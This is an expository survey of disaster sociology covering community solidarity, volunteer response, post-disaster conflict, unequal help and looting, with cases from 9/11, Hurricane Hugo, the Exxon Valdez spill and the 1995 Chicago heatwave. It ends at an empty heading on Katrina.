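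Nobody knows exactly how many people the boats carried. Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* cites estimates from 300,000 (South Street Seaport Museum) to 500,000 (Coast Guard), and Powers and Daily (2010), in *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster*, put the upper limit at a million. Mulvaney counts roughly 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels. The evacuation lasted about ten hours, so even the lowest estimate means about 30,000 people an hour.

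Mark Phillips, who ran a company with four dinner-cruise boats, was collecting engine oil in Brooklyn when he saw the smoke. He and several captains set off for Manhattan in a smaller boat, and Coast Guard and police boats repeatedly stopped and questioned them before one called for an escort. At the marina by the World Trade Center, Captain Dennis Miano had too few crew to move the *Royal Princess*. He took on Patrick Harris, who owned a sailing boat there, and two foreign tourists who had never worked on a boat. The Coast Guard directed the company's first trip, and after that the captains chose where to go. Later the boats carried medical teams, search dogs and body bags. By evening they had become a treatment area and a canteen for firefighters.

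At the tugboat company Reinauer Transportation, Ken Peterson normally made sure the tugs had crew, fuel and equipment. He asked the captains to volunteer, then did much the same job for whatever boats turned up. Mike Day, a Coast Guard lieutenant, worked with the harbour pilots to turn the pilot boat *New York* into a traffic control centre. Reinauer and the cruise company were extending organisations, since they kept their own staff and took on new work. The team on the pilot boat was much closer to an emergent group.

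Day's actions also show how an official can set a new norm. He and the pilots towed yachts worth millions of dollars out of the marina to make room, without knowing what permission he needed. When a man complained that boats were refuelling without a permit, Day told him that a "hierarchy of laws doctrine", which he had made up, allowed it. He was uneasy about letting some boats leave because they were so low in the water. He decided what to do by imagining himself on the television programme *60 Minutes*, trying to explain that he had slowed the evacuation because of a rule that made no sense.

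Plans existed for a ferry accident and for a gathering of ships the year before, but most of the boat operators had never heard of them. They managed without a plan partly because the work was easy to divide. Each crew could load, cross the harbour and unload on its own, and needed other crews mainly to keep the traffic moving. Similarly, in *Disaster management* (2016), Kendra told Delaware Public Media that people break a disaster into pieces they can handle locally. The crews also had the necessary skills and a tradition, backed by maritime law, of rescuing people in danger at sea, and the weather was clear. Volunteers would have fewer such advantages in a disaster that needs specialised equipment, or one long job that many groups must do together.

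The interviews come from people who took part in a celebrated success. If an overloaded boat had capsized, people might now remember the same improvisations as reckless.

### When there is too much help

Less than an hour after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, more medical staff, drivers and other helpers had arrived than the site could handle. By 10:30 that morning, about an hour and a half after the explosion, emergency rooms had treated 442 people and rescuers had brought out all but perhaps two of the living victims, so helpers who set out from other states that day were too late to save lives.

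New York had the same problem on a much larger scale. The ruins covered a small area and were dangerous, with broken steel hanging from the surrounding buildings, so untrained people could do little of the clearing work they usually do after a flood. Donated goods included items "of no conceivable use", according to the Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City*, and agencies already short of time had to find somewhere to store them. Officials began to call anything people brought in without permission "rebel food" or "renegade supplies". A steakhouse chain set up a barbecue near the ruins. Some rescue workers enjoyed the change of diet, but one official angrily told a staff meeting that a backyard barbecue was disrespectful to the dead.

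Security concerns made the friction worse, because the site was a crime scene and nobody knew whether another attack was coming. One official worried that somebody might have poisoned the chocolate chip cookies that children had sent with thank-you notes. The rules on identity badges tightened almost twice a day during the first week, and even contractors had trouble keeping up. By the end of that week some officials no longer wanted any volunteers, even those already there, and complained of "continual freelance medical practice".

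Kendra and Wachtendorf noted that most of the volunteers who managed to stay had come early, found an ally inside and needed almost no supervision. A military reserve officer took notes at planning meetings and arranged transport, and map specialists from local colleges produced images of the site. A police officer from Illinois stood guard. Several chiropractors talked their way into the emergency operations centre and treated the staff. Their skills were useful, but so was their ability to get past a guard, and a well-qualified stranger who arrived a week later might not have been let in.

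A flood or a tornado would cause less suspicion, so New York probably exaggerates how much volunteers and officials conflict in most disasters. Surplus donations are a more general problem, which researchers documented after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and several earlier disasters. *Strength of a City* nevertheless rejects the common complaint that "no one is in charge", since no single authority could direct hundreds of organisations and thousands of small groups from hour to hour. Staff had to evacuate the building that housed New York's emergency operations centre that morning, and it collapsed in the afternoon, but the response continued. This is good evidence that a response can survive the loss of its centre, but weaker evidence that the centre was unnecessary, because the city quickly set up another one.

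### New York after Hurricane Sandy

After Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York City in October 2012, local groups worked for much longer than those that responded to the tornado Zurcher studied. *Grassroots Relief Informal and Community Based Response to Extreme Weather Events* (2024), a draft, describes help from community centres, neighbourhood associations and activists from Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality. Most of them had not dealt with emergencies before. They helped with both the first response and the long recovery, sometimes alongside government agencies and sometimes in their place.

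In the Disaster Research Center's terms, these were mostly extending organisations. The activists already knew each other and had organising experience, which they used for a new purpose. This may be why the work lasted, since a crew formed only to clear one street has no reason to meet again afterwards. Neighbourhoods without such groups had less to build on. The draft focuses mainly on lessons from the successful efforts and has little on how often others failed or how many neighbourhoods had nobody to organise them.

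## Seven conditions that keep a stricken community together

In a town that has just lost its power supply, its shops and many of its houses, neighbours who quarrelled the week before commonly work side by side for several days. They do so even though supplies are short, somebody may be to blame and the police are busy, which would seem to make fights likely. Family ties and a shared sense of danger explain why one person pulls another out of the rubble, but they explain less well why a whole town, with its rival businesses, churches and city departments, stops arguing.

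Writers since Thucydides had noticed that calamity brings out the best and the worst in people, and Sorokin wrote in 1942 that it makes both saints and sinners. Dynes and Quarantelli (1975), in *Community Conflict*, thought this was true but of little use until someone could say which response occurs under which conditions. They drew on the Disaster Research Center's field studies of more than 100 natural disasters. Conflict was rare in the emergency period, which might last 36 hours in one community and four or five days in another, and it usually appeared later. They meant this as a relative difference, since every town had some conflict in the first days and some cooperation afterwards.

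### The seven conditions

Dynes and Quarantelli listed seven conditions associated with the absence of conflict. Two concern the danger, two concern the work it creates, and three concern people's attention and their relationships with each other.

The danger comes from outside the community. No local group causes a tornado, so neighbours have little reason to blame one another. Survivors often talk about the storm almost as if it were a human attacker, and attacks from outside are well known to create solidarity. Dynes and Quarantelli contrasted this with riots, mass purges and drastic currency devaluations. The people or organisations that cause these events belong to the society itself and are obvious targets for anger.

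People can also see and identify the danger. Everyone agrees that the wind or the shaking did the damage, which gives them something to organise around. When the source of a crisis is vague, it is unclear what to do about it, and people divide over the possible remedies. Dynes and Quarantelli thought some of the environmental problems then in the news had vague sources. They also mentioned the unrest on university campuses, for which people had proposed many different solutions.

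After the impact, most people agree on priorities. Saving lives comes first, and the rest follow in a rough order, which the sociologist Daniel Yutzy studied in Anchorage after the 1964 Alaska earthquake. This "emergency consensus" puts the good of the whole community ahead of the interests of any part of it, and people who pursue their own advantage face a good deal of social pressure. Riots lack this agreement because the parties are fighting over what the community's priorities should be.

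In a local disaster, the problems are urgent and their solutions fairly obvious. Nobody has to explain why a blocked road needs clearing today, or why people need food, shelter and medical care. In other crises, people may disagree about what the problem is or why they should solve it, and they can often put off the decision, which gives them time to argue.

Attention shifts to the present. In ordinary times, old disputes and worries about meeting future obligations can set people against each other. During the emergency, people think about the next few hours. They decide faster and have the satisfaction of seeing results almost at once. Dynes and Quarantelli noted that other kinds of large-scale stress do not always free people from their everyday concerns.

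Social distinctions weaken when a disaster harms people of every class and ethnic group and everyone can see that others are suffering too. After a private accident, the victim sees mainly people who were spared. If a crisis harms only one kind of person, people look for a reason, and their explanation can widen existing divisions.

Finally, people identify more strongly with the community. The event is dramatic and concerns life and death, and survivors soon think of it as "our" disaster. Almost anyone who wants useful work can find it, with few rules about how to do it, so people can easily see what they have contributed. Much of a community's everyday work, by contrast, takes place between people with opposing interests.

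### The therapeutic community

Charles Fritz had already called the solidarity and mutual help that appear just after a disaster a "therapeutic community". In *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), written in 1961, he asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions". He had come to this view gradually since 1943, through experience and research. He knew that many readers would find the question incredible, because they assumed that so much death and destruction must damage people and their relationships.

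Dynes and Quarantelli thought that a therapeutic community tends to have four effects:

- It eases personal and social conflicts that existed before the disaster.
- It prevents or weakens disorganised reactions to danger and loss.
- It reduces the self-destructive and antisocial behaviour that losses might otherwise cause.
- It gives people new motivation to do constructive work.

The effects on mental health are the least certain of these, and Quarantelli later called the subject hotly disputed. The argument about work is easier to assess because it proceeds in steps. *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* (1977), a paper on the Teton Dam flood in Idaho, describes the therapeutic community as a new social order that arises to meet the demands of the catastrophe. Dynes and Quarantelli used an idea from Ralph Turner, who helped develop emergent norm theory, to explain why such an order needs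 solidarity before it can work.

People can't sensibly divide up the new work that a disaster creates until they agree on what is most important. Anyone who takes on a new task must leave another undone, so a mechanic who spends the day searching collapsed houses needs some assurance that someone else will repair the ambulances. When people openly show solidarity, they give each other this assurance and confirm that each person's contribution matters. Dynes and Quarantelli concluded that solidarity was necessary for the new division of labour.

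"Necessary" seems too strong for the first hour, when people dig without wondering who is doing their other jobs. Leaving work undone also matters less when shops, schools and offices are closed. The argument is more convincing for the second or third day, when the work is more specialised and someone who neglects a task may put strangers at risk.

This solidarity makes things harder for people who come from elsewhere to help. Dynes and Quarantelli found that communities became more hostile to outsiders during the emergency, even to organisations doing essential work. Salvation Army workers who openly sympathised with the victims often counted as insiders wherever they came from, while Red Cross staff who kept a professional distance did not. The same hostility contributes to quarrels with relief agencies during recovery.

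### Barton's altruistic community

The seven conditions describe communities and are of little help in explaining how any one resident comes to help. Allen Barton had worked on this problem since 1961, when the National Academy of Sciences had him review the disaster research for a programme concerned mainly with civil defence in a nuclear war. Most of the studies he read were about tornadoes, explosions and floods that had struck one town or a few. He worried that planners who extrapolated from these to a nuclear attack on a whole country might conclude that nuclear war was a workable strategy.

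Barton therefore chose a much broader subject, "collective stress", which occurs when many members of a society do not get the conditions of life they expect from it. *Communities in Disaster* (Barton, 1970) considered long-lasting stresses such as economic depression and chronic poverty as well as earthquakes and atomic bombing. He returned to his model of the "altruistic community" in a chapter of *What Is a Disaster?* (2005), a collection that Quarantelli edited with the sociologist Ronald Perry. Of the model's 71 propositions, 39 relate one characteristic of individuals to another, 23 describe how the community affects individuals, and nine concern the community as a whole. Put simply, people learn of others' losses, sympathise with the victims, come to feel that they ought to help, and do so if they can.

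People are more likely to hear of losses that are sudden, severe and widespread. If the victims come from every part of the town, most residents will know one of them. People are also more likely to talk about the disaster when others are doing so. Newspapers and broadcasters cover what their audiences are discussing, which leads to more discussion.

Sympathy increases when people live near the victims, have met them, or can see how badly they have suffered. A very large number of victims can reduce it, because onlookers may feel overwhelmed or fear that they would have to give up too much. People's own losses can also distract them from the losses of others. But someone with a damaged roof whose neighbours have lost their homes may feel lucky and want to help. Barton thought such comparisons could make badly affected people feel less deprived than those on the edge of the damage, who seldom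 meet anyone worse off.

The next step is a sense of obligation. When people see others helping, they suppose that they are expected to help too. The first helpers therefore bring in more, which Barton called a "snowball" effect. A town can cooperate a great deal without everybody being especially generous, since people whose own motivation is weak will join in once enough others have. They still need the means to help. Injuries, a lack of skills or a washed-out road may stop them, and a severe enough disaster destroys a community's capacity to help itself.

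All of this depends on whether people blame the victims. If a disaster "could happen to anyone", few will think that the victims deserved it. Barton expected blame to reduce both sympathy and the sense of obligation. Marjanovic, Greenglass and colleagues (2009) tested a similar idea from the psychologist Bernard Weiner, hypothesising that people who held the victims of a disaster responsible would indirectly become less willing to help. One study varied how responsible the victims of an invented earthquake seemed, and the other surveyed attitudes towards the victims of Hurricane Katrina. Both supported Weiner's theory. Neither study closely resembles neighbours rescuing each other, but an experiment can vary blame while keeping the rest of the disaster the same, which fieldworkers cannot do.

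### Why chronic suffering evokes less help

Barton wanted to know why the public and the government respond so readily to the victims of a flood and so little to people who are always poor. The number of deaths does not explain the difference, since by one estimate he cites, famines killed about 75 million people in the twentieth century, over ten times as many as earthquakes, cyclones and floods combined. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that malnutrition, bad water and poor health care in India caused as many deaths over the years as the great famines under authoritarian socialist governments, but these deaths attracted far less attention than a sudden disaster would have.

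In Barton's model, chronic poverty weakens nearly every step that leads to help. It gets worse slowly, so there is no one day when everyone starts talking about it. Poor people often live apart from richer ones, who may never meet them. Some are ashamed and say little, especially where people see poverty or unemployment as a personal failure, so others in the same position do not learn how many they are. People with AIDS had to organise and persuade each other to speak openly to overcome this silence.

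Some people may also benefit from the deprivation. An employer who pays low wages, or a taxpayer who does not want to fund better institutions, has a reason to keep the subject out of the news or to blame the poor. Hardly anyone benefits from an earthquake in this way, so fewer powerful people have a reason to hide it.

Barton's evidence on the news media is more mixed. A study of how the New York Times covered natural disasters from 1964 to 1995 found that the numbers of dead and homeless and the estimated cost were the main predictors of coverage, and that the victims' race or region made no significant difference. This fits the view that severity attracts attention, but the study covered only natural disasters, so it cannot show that chronic suffering attracts less. Severity also doesn't guarantee coverage, and people who don't know about a disaster won't help, however sudden and large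 it is. The Tangshan earthquake of 1976 killed 250,000 people, but the Chinese government kept foreigners out of the city for years, and the newspaper's first story about it appeared nine years later.

Barton acknowledged that he had based the model mainly on local communities in the United States. He also regretted saying so little about how victims organise themselves, which he attributed to disaster studies that treated them as passive recipients of help. He suggested applying the model in reverse to cases in which members of a community round up and murder a minority. If blame and a lack of contact make people less helpful, they should also be common in such cases, and checking this would be a much harder test of the model than studying another flood.

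### Solnit and communitas

The essayist Rebecca Solnit's book *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) brought the idea to a wider public. It covers disasters from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina, including the Halifax explosion, the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Solnit describes people who fed and sheltered strangers and often felt a surprising joy. She argues that such moments reveal a desire for connection and purpose that ordinary life does not satisfy.

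Matthewman and Uekusa (2021), in *Theorizing disaster communitas*, call this experience *communitas*, a term from the anthropologist Victor Turner. Turner used it for the bond between people who temporarily leave their usual ranks and meet as equals, as in rites of passage. In Halifax, for example, longshoremen risked their lives to move other munitions ships away from the fire, cafés gave away meals, and the city became known as the City of Comrades.

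Matthewman and Uekusa complain that researchers have rediscovered this solidarity many times and given it many names, such as "post-disaster utopia", without adequately explaining when it arises. From the case studies they draw five reasons for it:

- The threat and the damage are public, and suffering together binds people to each other.
- Official help is often late or insufficient, so people have to rely on one another.
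- Taking action helps people to make sense of what has happened and to feel better.
- Nobody in the community is to blame.
- Human beings are social and inclined to help.

The shared suffering and the absence of local blame closely match two of Dynes and Quarantelli's conditions. The failure of official help adds to their list, and it suggests that people might help each other less where authorities are very efficient. Human sociability can't explain the pattern, however, because people have the same nature in a riot or a bitter planning dispute. Solnit's argument has a similar problem, since it is unclear why disasters should show what people are really like any more than the quarrels that return a few weeks later.

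Matthewman and Uekusa are more cautious than Solnit about equality. They note that isolated people, minorities and the poor consistently do worse in disasters, and that aid tends to go to the groups people notice or think deserving. After Katrina, news organisations called the mostly Black residents who had fled New Orleans "refugees", as if they were no longer Americans. So Dynes and Quarantelli probably exaggerated when they wrote that a disaster may strike all groups indiscriminately. In the first days, whether people believe that everyone has suffered together may matter more than whether everyone has, and people in less damaged districts may find this easier to believe.

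### How strong is the theory?

Dynes and Quarantelli worked out their seven conditions after the fieldwork, which the center had not designed mainly to investigate conflict. Many of the examples come from the center's unpublished files and are hard to check. Dynes and Quarantelli did not weight the conditions or record which ones were present in each disaster. Most of the events seem to have had most of the conditions and little early conflict, so it is impossible to tell from them which conditions matter most or how many a community could do without. The conditions also reinforce each other in complex ways, as Dynes and Quarantelli recognised.

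The contrasts with other crises are less informative than they seem. A riot is already a conflict, so it isn't surprising that the people in it disagree about priorities. Events that have only some of the conditions would be more useful comparisons. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since a focus on the present, weaker social distinctions and a stronger sense of community could all result from people working together. In that case, these three conditions would describe solidarity more than explain it.

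After Hurricane Camille struck the Gulf Coast in 1969, strong disagreements broke out very early in some Mississippi communities. Dynes and Quarantelli argued that such exceptions were rare and that social conditions before the disaster could explain them. But none of their seven conditions describes a community before the disaster, so they had to rely on factors outside their list to explain the exceptions.

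Other evidence suggests that this omission is serious. An article in Sunstone, a magazine about Mormon life, argues that people's values and behaviour before a disaster best predict what they will do afterwards. About 80 percent of the victims of the Teton Dam flood lived in a single twenty-mile stretch where nearly 95 percent of people were Mormons. The article claims that mutual concern normally fades after a few days unless a community has had unusually strong teaching in such values. This is a single case from a sympathetic source, but Barton also thought that the Mormons' tradition of communal help made a difference. Matthewman and Uekusa cite a study of a small Texas community after Hurricane Ike, which found that leadership, community size and how close people were beforehand all mattered.

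The sociologist Eric Klinenberg's study of the 1995 Chicago heatwave comes nearer to a controlled comparison. Matthewman and Uekusa report that the adjacent districts of North and South Lawndale had the same weather and similar levels of poverty, but the death rate in North Lawndale was ten times higher. Many residents and businesses had left North Lawndale, and fear of crime kept people indoors. South Lawndale had busy streets and air-conditioned shops where old people could cool off and neighbours would notice them. Heat is unusual because it damages no buildings and gives people little to gather around, but this makes it a useful test of how much a community depends on conditions that existed before the disaster.

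The best evidence for Dynes and Quarantelli's argument is probably the timing. Urgency and attention to the present fade within days, and conflict then tends to increase among the same people. Comparing a town with itself over time avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between towns. It does not show which of the conditions is responsible, because several of them weaken together as outside aid begins to decline.

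*Blame Assignment in a Diffuse Disaster Situation* (1984) describes a case of air pollution in which at least two of the conditions were missing, because the danger was hard to identify and the suspected source was a local company. Blaming the company for the pollution and for health problems helped a citizens' group to mobilise, but it also delayed the group's action on the problem. When members began to blame the company less, their solidarity declined. This is roughly what Dynes and Quarantelli would predict, since a culprit inside the community can unite some residents but is unlikely to unite all of them.

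## When local cooperation breaks down

The solidarity of the first days after a disaster does not last, and some communities never have much of it. Residents argue over blame and aid, and pollution can divide a town for years. Some victims get much less help than others. People loot on a large scale in a few disasters, and officials sometimes respond as if this were happening when it isn't.

### Conflict after the emergency

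Dynes and Quarantelli noticed that the emergency often ended on a particular morning. After days in working clothes, most officials came to work in suits and ties or skirts, without having discussed it. They called this "white shirt day". At about the same time, schools, cinemas, fur shops and bill collectors announced that they were open again. The power still failed and the telephones still didn't work properly, but people now treated these as ordinary nuisances.

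The quarrels that followed were mostly about blame and aid. Blame was more common after industrial accidents, but floods and hurricanes could also cause it because they give some warning. The people responsible for predicting where the water will go, alerting the public and evacuating residents may fail to do so. After a flood in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, residents complained that the Weather Service had not made the danger clear and that the police and civil defence agencies had done too little.

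The large amount of aid that followed the 1964 Alaska earthquake eventually caused trouble. Many towns had more money and more choices about rebuilding than ever before, and local organisations got on well as long as the supply seemed unlimited. When state and federal help began to slow, the organisations rushed to claim what was left, each saying it had the greatest need or the best use for it. Sometimes they also argued over who should do which work, since groups that had taken on new tasks during the emergency did not always want to give them back.

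Residents, meanwhile, were angry with relief agencies, which had given out aid during the emergency with hardly a question but now asked about need, financial responsibility and intended use. The questions were routine, but people who had just lost their homes found them heartless. Most of the hostility went to organisations from outside the community. For example, people might criticise the national civil defence agency while praising its local officials. Households competed with each other less than organisations did, possibly because people who have suffered have a moral claim that organisations lack.

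Dynes and Quarantelli thought these conflicts did little damage, because a common opponent kept residents united and some arguing between organisations is normal in an American town. When the center's staff returned to cities such as Anchorage, Topeka and Wilkes-Barre years later, they found high morale and few lasting changes. But their research was mainly about organisations, and a city's hospitals and departments can recover while many of its households do not. After Hurricane Camille, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker charity, called the relief effort highly discriminatory. Dynes and Quarantelli discussed how charges of racial discrimination could worsen local conflict, but not whether this one was true.

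Conflict during recovery probably varies between countries, because people blame whoever is responsible for the response. Where the national government is in charge, conflict is more likely to become a fight between political parties. The floods in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024 fit this description, although the anger came very early. More than 220 people died. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones only after eight in the evening, when water had already trapped many of the victims. Thousands of volunteers walked out of the city of Valencia with brooms and shovels to help the flooded suburbs. In the same week, on 3 November, people in the badly damaged town of Paiporta threw mud at the king and the prime minister, so residents can cooperate with each other while being furious at officials. The regional and national governments, which different parties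 controlled, spent the following months blaming each other.

### How long help lasts

Surveys better show what happens to ordinary households. Hurricane Hugo crossed the Carolinas on 22 September 1989, killing 33 people there and causing more than $5 billion of damage. *In Search of Altruistic Community* (Kaniasty and Norris, 1995) reports interviews, held a year later, with 1,000 adults in two cities that Hugo had struck, Charleston and Charlotte, and two that it had not, Greenville and Savannah. Respondents said how often they had received and given 16 kinds of help in the two months after the storm, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (many times). The table gives some of the average scores, grouped by how much people had lost.

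| Type of help | No loss | Low loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help with cleaning up | 1.58 | 2.22 | 2.75 |
| Gave help with cleaning up | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| Received tools or equipment | 1.29 | 1.82 | 2.26 |
| Received meals or groceries | 1.52 | 2.18 | 2.61 |
| Received money | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Received expressions of interest | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.26 |

People who had lost more received more help, especially practical help. They also gave more help. Emotional support was the most common kind, but it depended less on how much people had lost, since people comfort each other in ordinary times too.

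The scores depend on year-old memories. To check how reliable such memories are, the researchers had asked 53 people in Charleston the same questions twice, nine months apart. The respondents reported receiving more help the second time they were asked, but those who reported the most help the first time generally did so again. The survey therefore probably exaggerates how much help there was, but its comparisons between groups are more reliable.

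Psychologists distinguish the help people receive from their belief that help would be there if they needed it. People usually receive more help after a disaster, but this belief often weakens later. Norris and Kaniasty interviewed 498 victims of Hurricane Hugo 12 and 24 months after the storm, and 404 victims of Hurricane Andrew after 6 and 28 months. People who had received more help early on kept more of their confidence that others would help, and this confidence partly explained how distressed they were later.

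Support falls short for several reasons. The friends and relatives people would normally turn to are often victims too, and some have moved away or died. People give up their usual social activities, get tired and irritable, and want to talk about the disaster with friends who have heard enough about it. In a study of floods in Kentucky, people's own losses mainly reduced their confidence in their relatives, while the destruction of the whole community did more to reduce their confidence in everyone else.

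Early help is not guaranteed either. Norris, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *Social support mobilization and deterioration after Mexico's 1999 flood*, interviewed survivors in two cities 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after a disaster that killed more than 400 people. In Teziutlán, where hillsides had collapsed, the authorities moved families to a new settlement outside the city, and a bus ride into town cost a quarter of a day's pay. Survivors there reported little more help than the Mexican norm and had much less confidence that others would support them. The differences between the cities, and between men and women, grew over the course of the interviews, although the researchers had expected them to disappear by the end. Moving people to safety may have separated them from those most likely to help, but the study cannot distinguish the effect of the move from that of the deaths.

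Even support that continues may become less effective. Simply Psychology's *Social Support Reduces PTSD After Disasters, But Its Effectiveness Fades Over Time* describes a 2024 study by Chenyi Ma and two colleagues, based on interviews with 658 survivors of Hurricane Ike. The study found that support protected people against post-traumatic stress, but the benefit weakened over 18 months.

### A town divided by an oil spill

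On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and leaked at least 11 million gallons of oil. Cordova, a town of about 2,350 people with no road link to other towns, depended on fishing in the sound. Its herring and pink salmon fisheries collapsed in 1992 and 1993. A fishing permit worth $400,000 in 1988 was worth less than $70,000 by 2004.

Sociologists have studied Cordova, Alaska, since the year of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) describes the town as a "corrosive community", a term from the sociologist William Freudenburg. Blame, distrust and litigation divide such a community for years, typically after contamination or an industrial accident. People cannot be sure how badly the pollution has harmed them or whether it is over. They lose trust in the companies and government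 agencies that should have prevented it, and they argue over who was at fault. If they go to court, the case keeps reminding them of what happened.

In Cordova the case lasted almost twenty years. Before the trial, Exxon's lawyers questioned the plaintiffs under oath and demanded their tax returns and business records. In 1994 a jury awarded more than 40,000 plaintiffs over $5 billion in punitive damages, and Exxon appealed repeatedly. An appeals court cut the award to $2.5 billion in 2006, and the US Supreme Court reduced it to about $500 million in 2008.

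The researchers scored, on a scale from 0 to 35, how often distressing thoughts about the spill intruded on people. Litigants averaged higher scores than other residents throughout.

| Year | Litigants | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 1992 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 2000 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| 2006 | 16.2 | 11.3 |

In 1992, both working in fishing and being a litigant were associated with higher stress, but by 2000 only being a litigant was. In *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) concluded that litigation prevents timely recovery and suggested alternatives.

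This is plausible, but the people who sued were probably those the spill had hurt most, and the comparison between 1992 and 2000 does not account for individual losses. The reported fit of the 2000 model is also too low for the size of its litigation effect, so one of those figures may be a misprint. Picou and Martin's language about Exxon, which had subpoenaed data from independent researchers, is openly hostile. They wrote that the gap between litigants and other residents had grown over time. That was true up to 2000, but by 2006 the gap had narrowed because the other residents' scores had risen.

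Cordova may also have been unusual. An account published by the United Nations University describes it as "already a conflict-ridden town" before 1989, so the spill may have added to existing conflicts. According to the same account, this impression could be wrong, because researchers collected more data in Cordova than in other towns. The clean-up did cause disputes of its own, including over who got hired and which fishermen were willing to help. Some people in Cordova took jobs on the clean-up and others resented it, whereas volunteers clear the streets together after a tornado.

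By 2006, 64 percent of respondents thought Cordova was more fragmented than before the spill. But 94 percent called it a good place to raise children, and 55 percent said the litigation rarely bothered them. About 40 percent did not trust the federal government at all, while 77 percent had a great deal of trust in their relatives. People in Cordova had lost more faith in distant institutions than in each other, so "corrosive" seems a little too strong for the town as a whole.

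### Does the cause of a disaster matter?

Picou and Martin think that technological disasters, which people cause, do more lasting harm than natural ones. Quarantelli disagreed. In *Similarities and Differences in Institutional Responses to Natural and Technological Disasters*, he argued that planners should prepare for disasters in general instead of for each type of cause, though he also discussed eight important ways in which he thought disasters differed. A year later, *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991) again challenged the distinction between "acts of God" and disasters caused by people. According to *Disaster Research*, sociologists have almost entirely abandoned that distinction.

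The evidence is mixed on whether technological disasters cause more stress than natural ones. Picou and Martin cite a review of 177 studies that found they do. But Norris, who led that review, later wrote with her colleagues that a disaster's location predicted its effects better than its type did. Survivors in developing countries tended to do worst. *The Exxon Valdez and BP Oil Spills* compares residents of Cordova with people on the coast of Alabama five months after the BP spill of 2010, and finds similarly high stress in both places. This suggests that Cordova was not an isolated case, but comparing two oil spills cannot show how oil spills differ from hurricanes.

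Much of the disagreement is about timing. Quarantelli was mostly interested in the emergency period, when people need rescue and shelter whatever caused the damage. Freudenburg and Picou were interested in the years that followed. Dynes and Quarantelli had also written that conflict over blame occurs mainly after human-caused disasters, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

Whether people can find someone to blame for a disaster probably matters more than what caused it. After Katrina, New Orleans residents blamed the engineers whose levees had failed. PWSRCAC's *Coping With Technological Disasters* (2021), a guidebook from a citizens' council in Prince William Sound, describes the line between natural and technological disasters as "increasingly blurred". If so, towns hit by floods and wildfires can expect more long disputes like Cordova's.

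### Who gets less help

In the Hugo surveys, Black and white respondents who had lost nothing reported receiving similar amounts of help. Black victims received less practical help, information and emotional support than white victims with similar losses. Victims with only eight years of schooling received less practical and emotional help than better-educated victims. Kaniasty and Norris called this a "pattern of neglect" and found it again after Hurricane Andrew, when Black victims reported less help from friends, relatives and neighbours.

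Race had a fairly small effect on how much practical help people received, and how much they had lost was a far better predictor. But Black people's disadvantage relative to white people was greatest among those who needed help most.

This need not mean that anyone refused to help. Friends and relatives provide most of the support after a disaster, and in these cities Black and white people mostly lived in different neighbourhoods. A poor victim's friends are likely to be poor too and to have problems of their own. Even if every household helps the people it knows as generously as it can, some groups will still get much less.

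Old people generally received less help than younger ones, but they received as much as anyone else when the storm had injured them or put their lives in danger. Kaniasty and Norris suggest that people readily think of the old as physically frail but do not notice their financial losses, partly because older people's houses are often cheaper and free of debt.

Inequality affected people's risk before the storm arrived. Aptekar writes that in McClellanville, South Carolina, most white families drove inland to stay with friends or relatives, while most Black families went to the official shelter, a high school half a mile from the sea and only about 20 feet above it. The storm surge flooded the school that night. The people inside could have done little about the shelter's location, however well they helped one another.

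### Dying alone in Chicago

In July 1995, a week of extreme heat killed 739 more people in Chicago than would normally have died. Eric Klinenberg compared North and South Lawndale and also examined how the victims had died, in what he called a "social autopsy". Many were old people who died alone behind locked doors and closed windows. Men were more likely to die than women, although more old women lived alone. Klinenberg thought old men were more likely to have lost touch with friends and family. Latinos made up about a quarter of the city's population but only 2 percent of the deaths, which he attributed largely to the crowded, busy neighbourhoods where many of them lived.

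A collapsed house attracts rescuers, but a closed window on a hot day gives little sign that someone inside is in danger. The city's response also came late, and the mayor publicly questioned the medical examiner's count of the dead.

The sociologist Mitchell Duneier objected that a difference between two districts does not show why particular people died. The victims in North Lawndale may not have been its most isolated residents, and the district could have differed from its neighbour in other ways. The objection to the comparison is reasonable, but it matters less for the finding that so many people died alone, which is based on the circumstances of individual deaths.

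### When people loot

Quarantelli and Dynes compared disasters with the 1960s riots in American cities and concluded that looting was a different kind of behaviour in each.

| | Typical disaster in a Western society | Riot |
|---|---|---|
| **How common** | Rare | Very common |
| **How people do it** | Secretly | Openly |
| **Who does it** | Individuals | Groups of relatives or friends |
| **What they take** | Whatever they happen to find | Goods from places they have chosen |
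| **What others think** | They condemn it | Many support it |

People in a riot temporarily change their ideas about whose property it is acceptable to take, whereas the emergency consensus in a disaster strengthens the rule against taking things for oneself. Disasters leave many shops unguarded, but this alone is not enough to cause looting.

Hugo also provided the best-known exception. A few days before it reached South Carolina, it devastated St Croix in the US Virgin Islands. People there looted shops openly and on a huge scale, and President George H. W. Bush sent troops. According to Quarantelli, youth gangs began the looting and many other residents joined in, including some who were comfortably off. He pointed to the scale of the damage, severe inequality, everyday tolerance of petty theft and a police force that people did not respect. People in Charleston helped one another after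 the same storm, so differences between the two societies must explain much of the contrast.

After the earthquake of 27 February 2010, crowds in Concepción, Chile, emptied supermarkets, some people taking food and nappies and others televisions. The government imposed a curfew and sent in soldiers. Residents also built barricades and patrolled their streets at night because of rumours that looters from other districts were coming for their homes, but in most places no looters came. Neighbours cooperated on the patrols, organising rotas and sharing meals, but this cooperation depended on fear of people from nearby districts.

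Chile also has more inequality than most developed countries, so Quarantelli's explanation may apply there. But many unequal places have had disasters without mass looting. He derived his conditions from the exceptions after they happened, and nobody has shown that they can predict the next one.

### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

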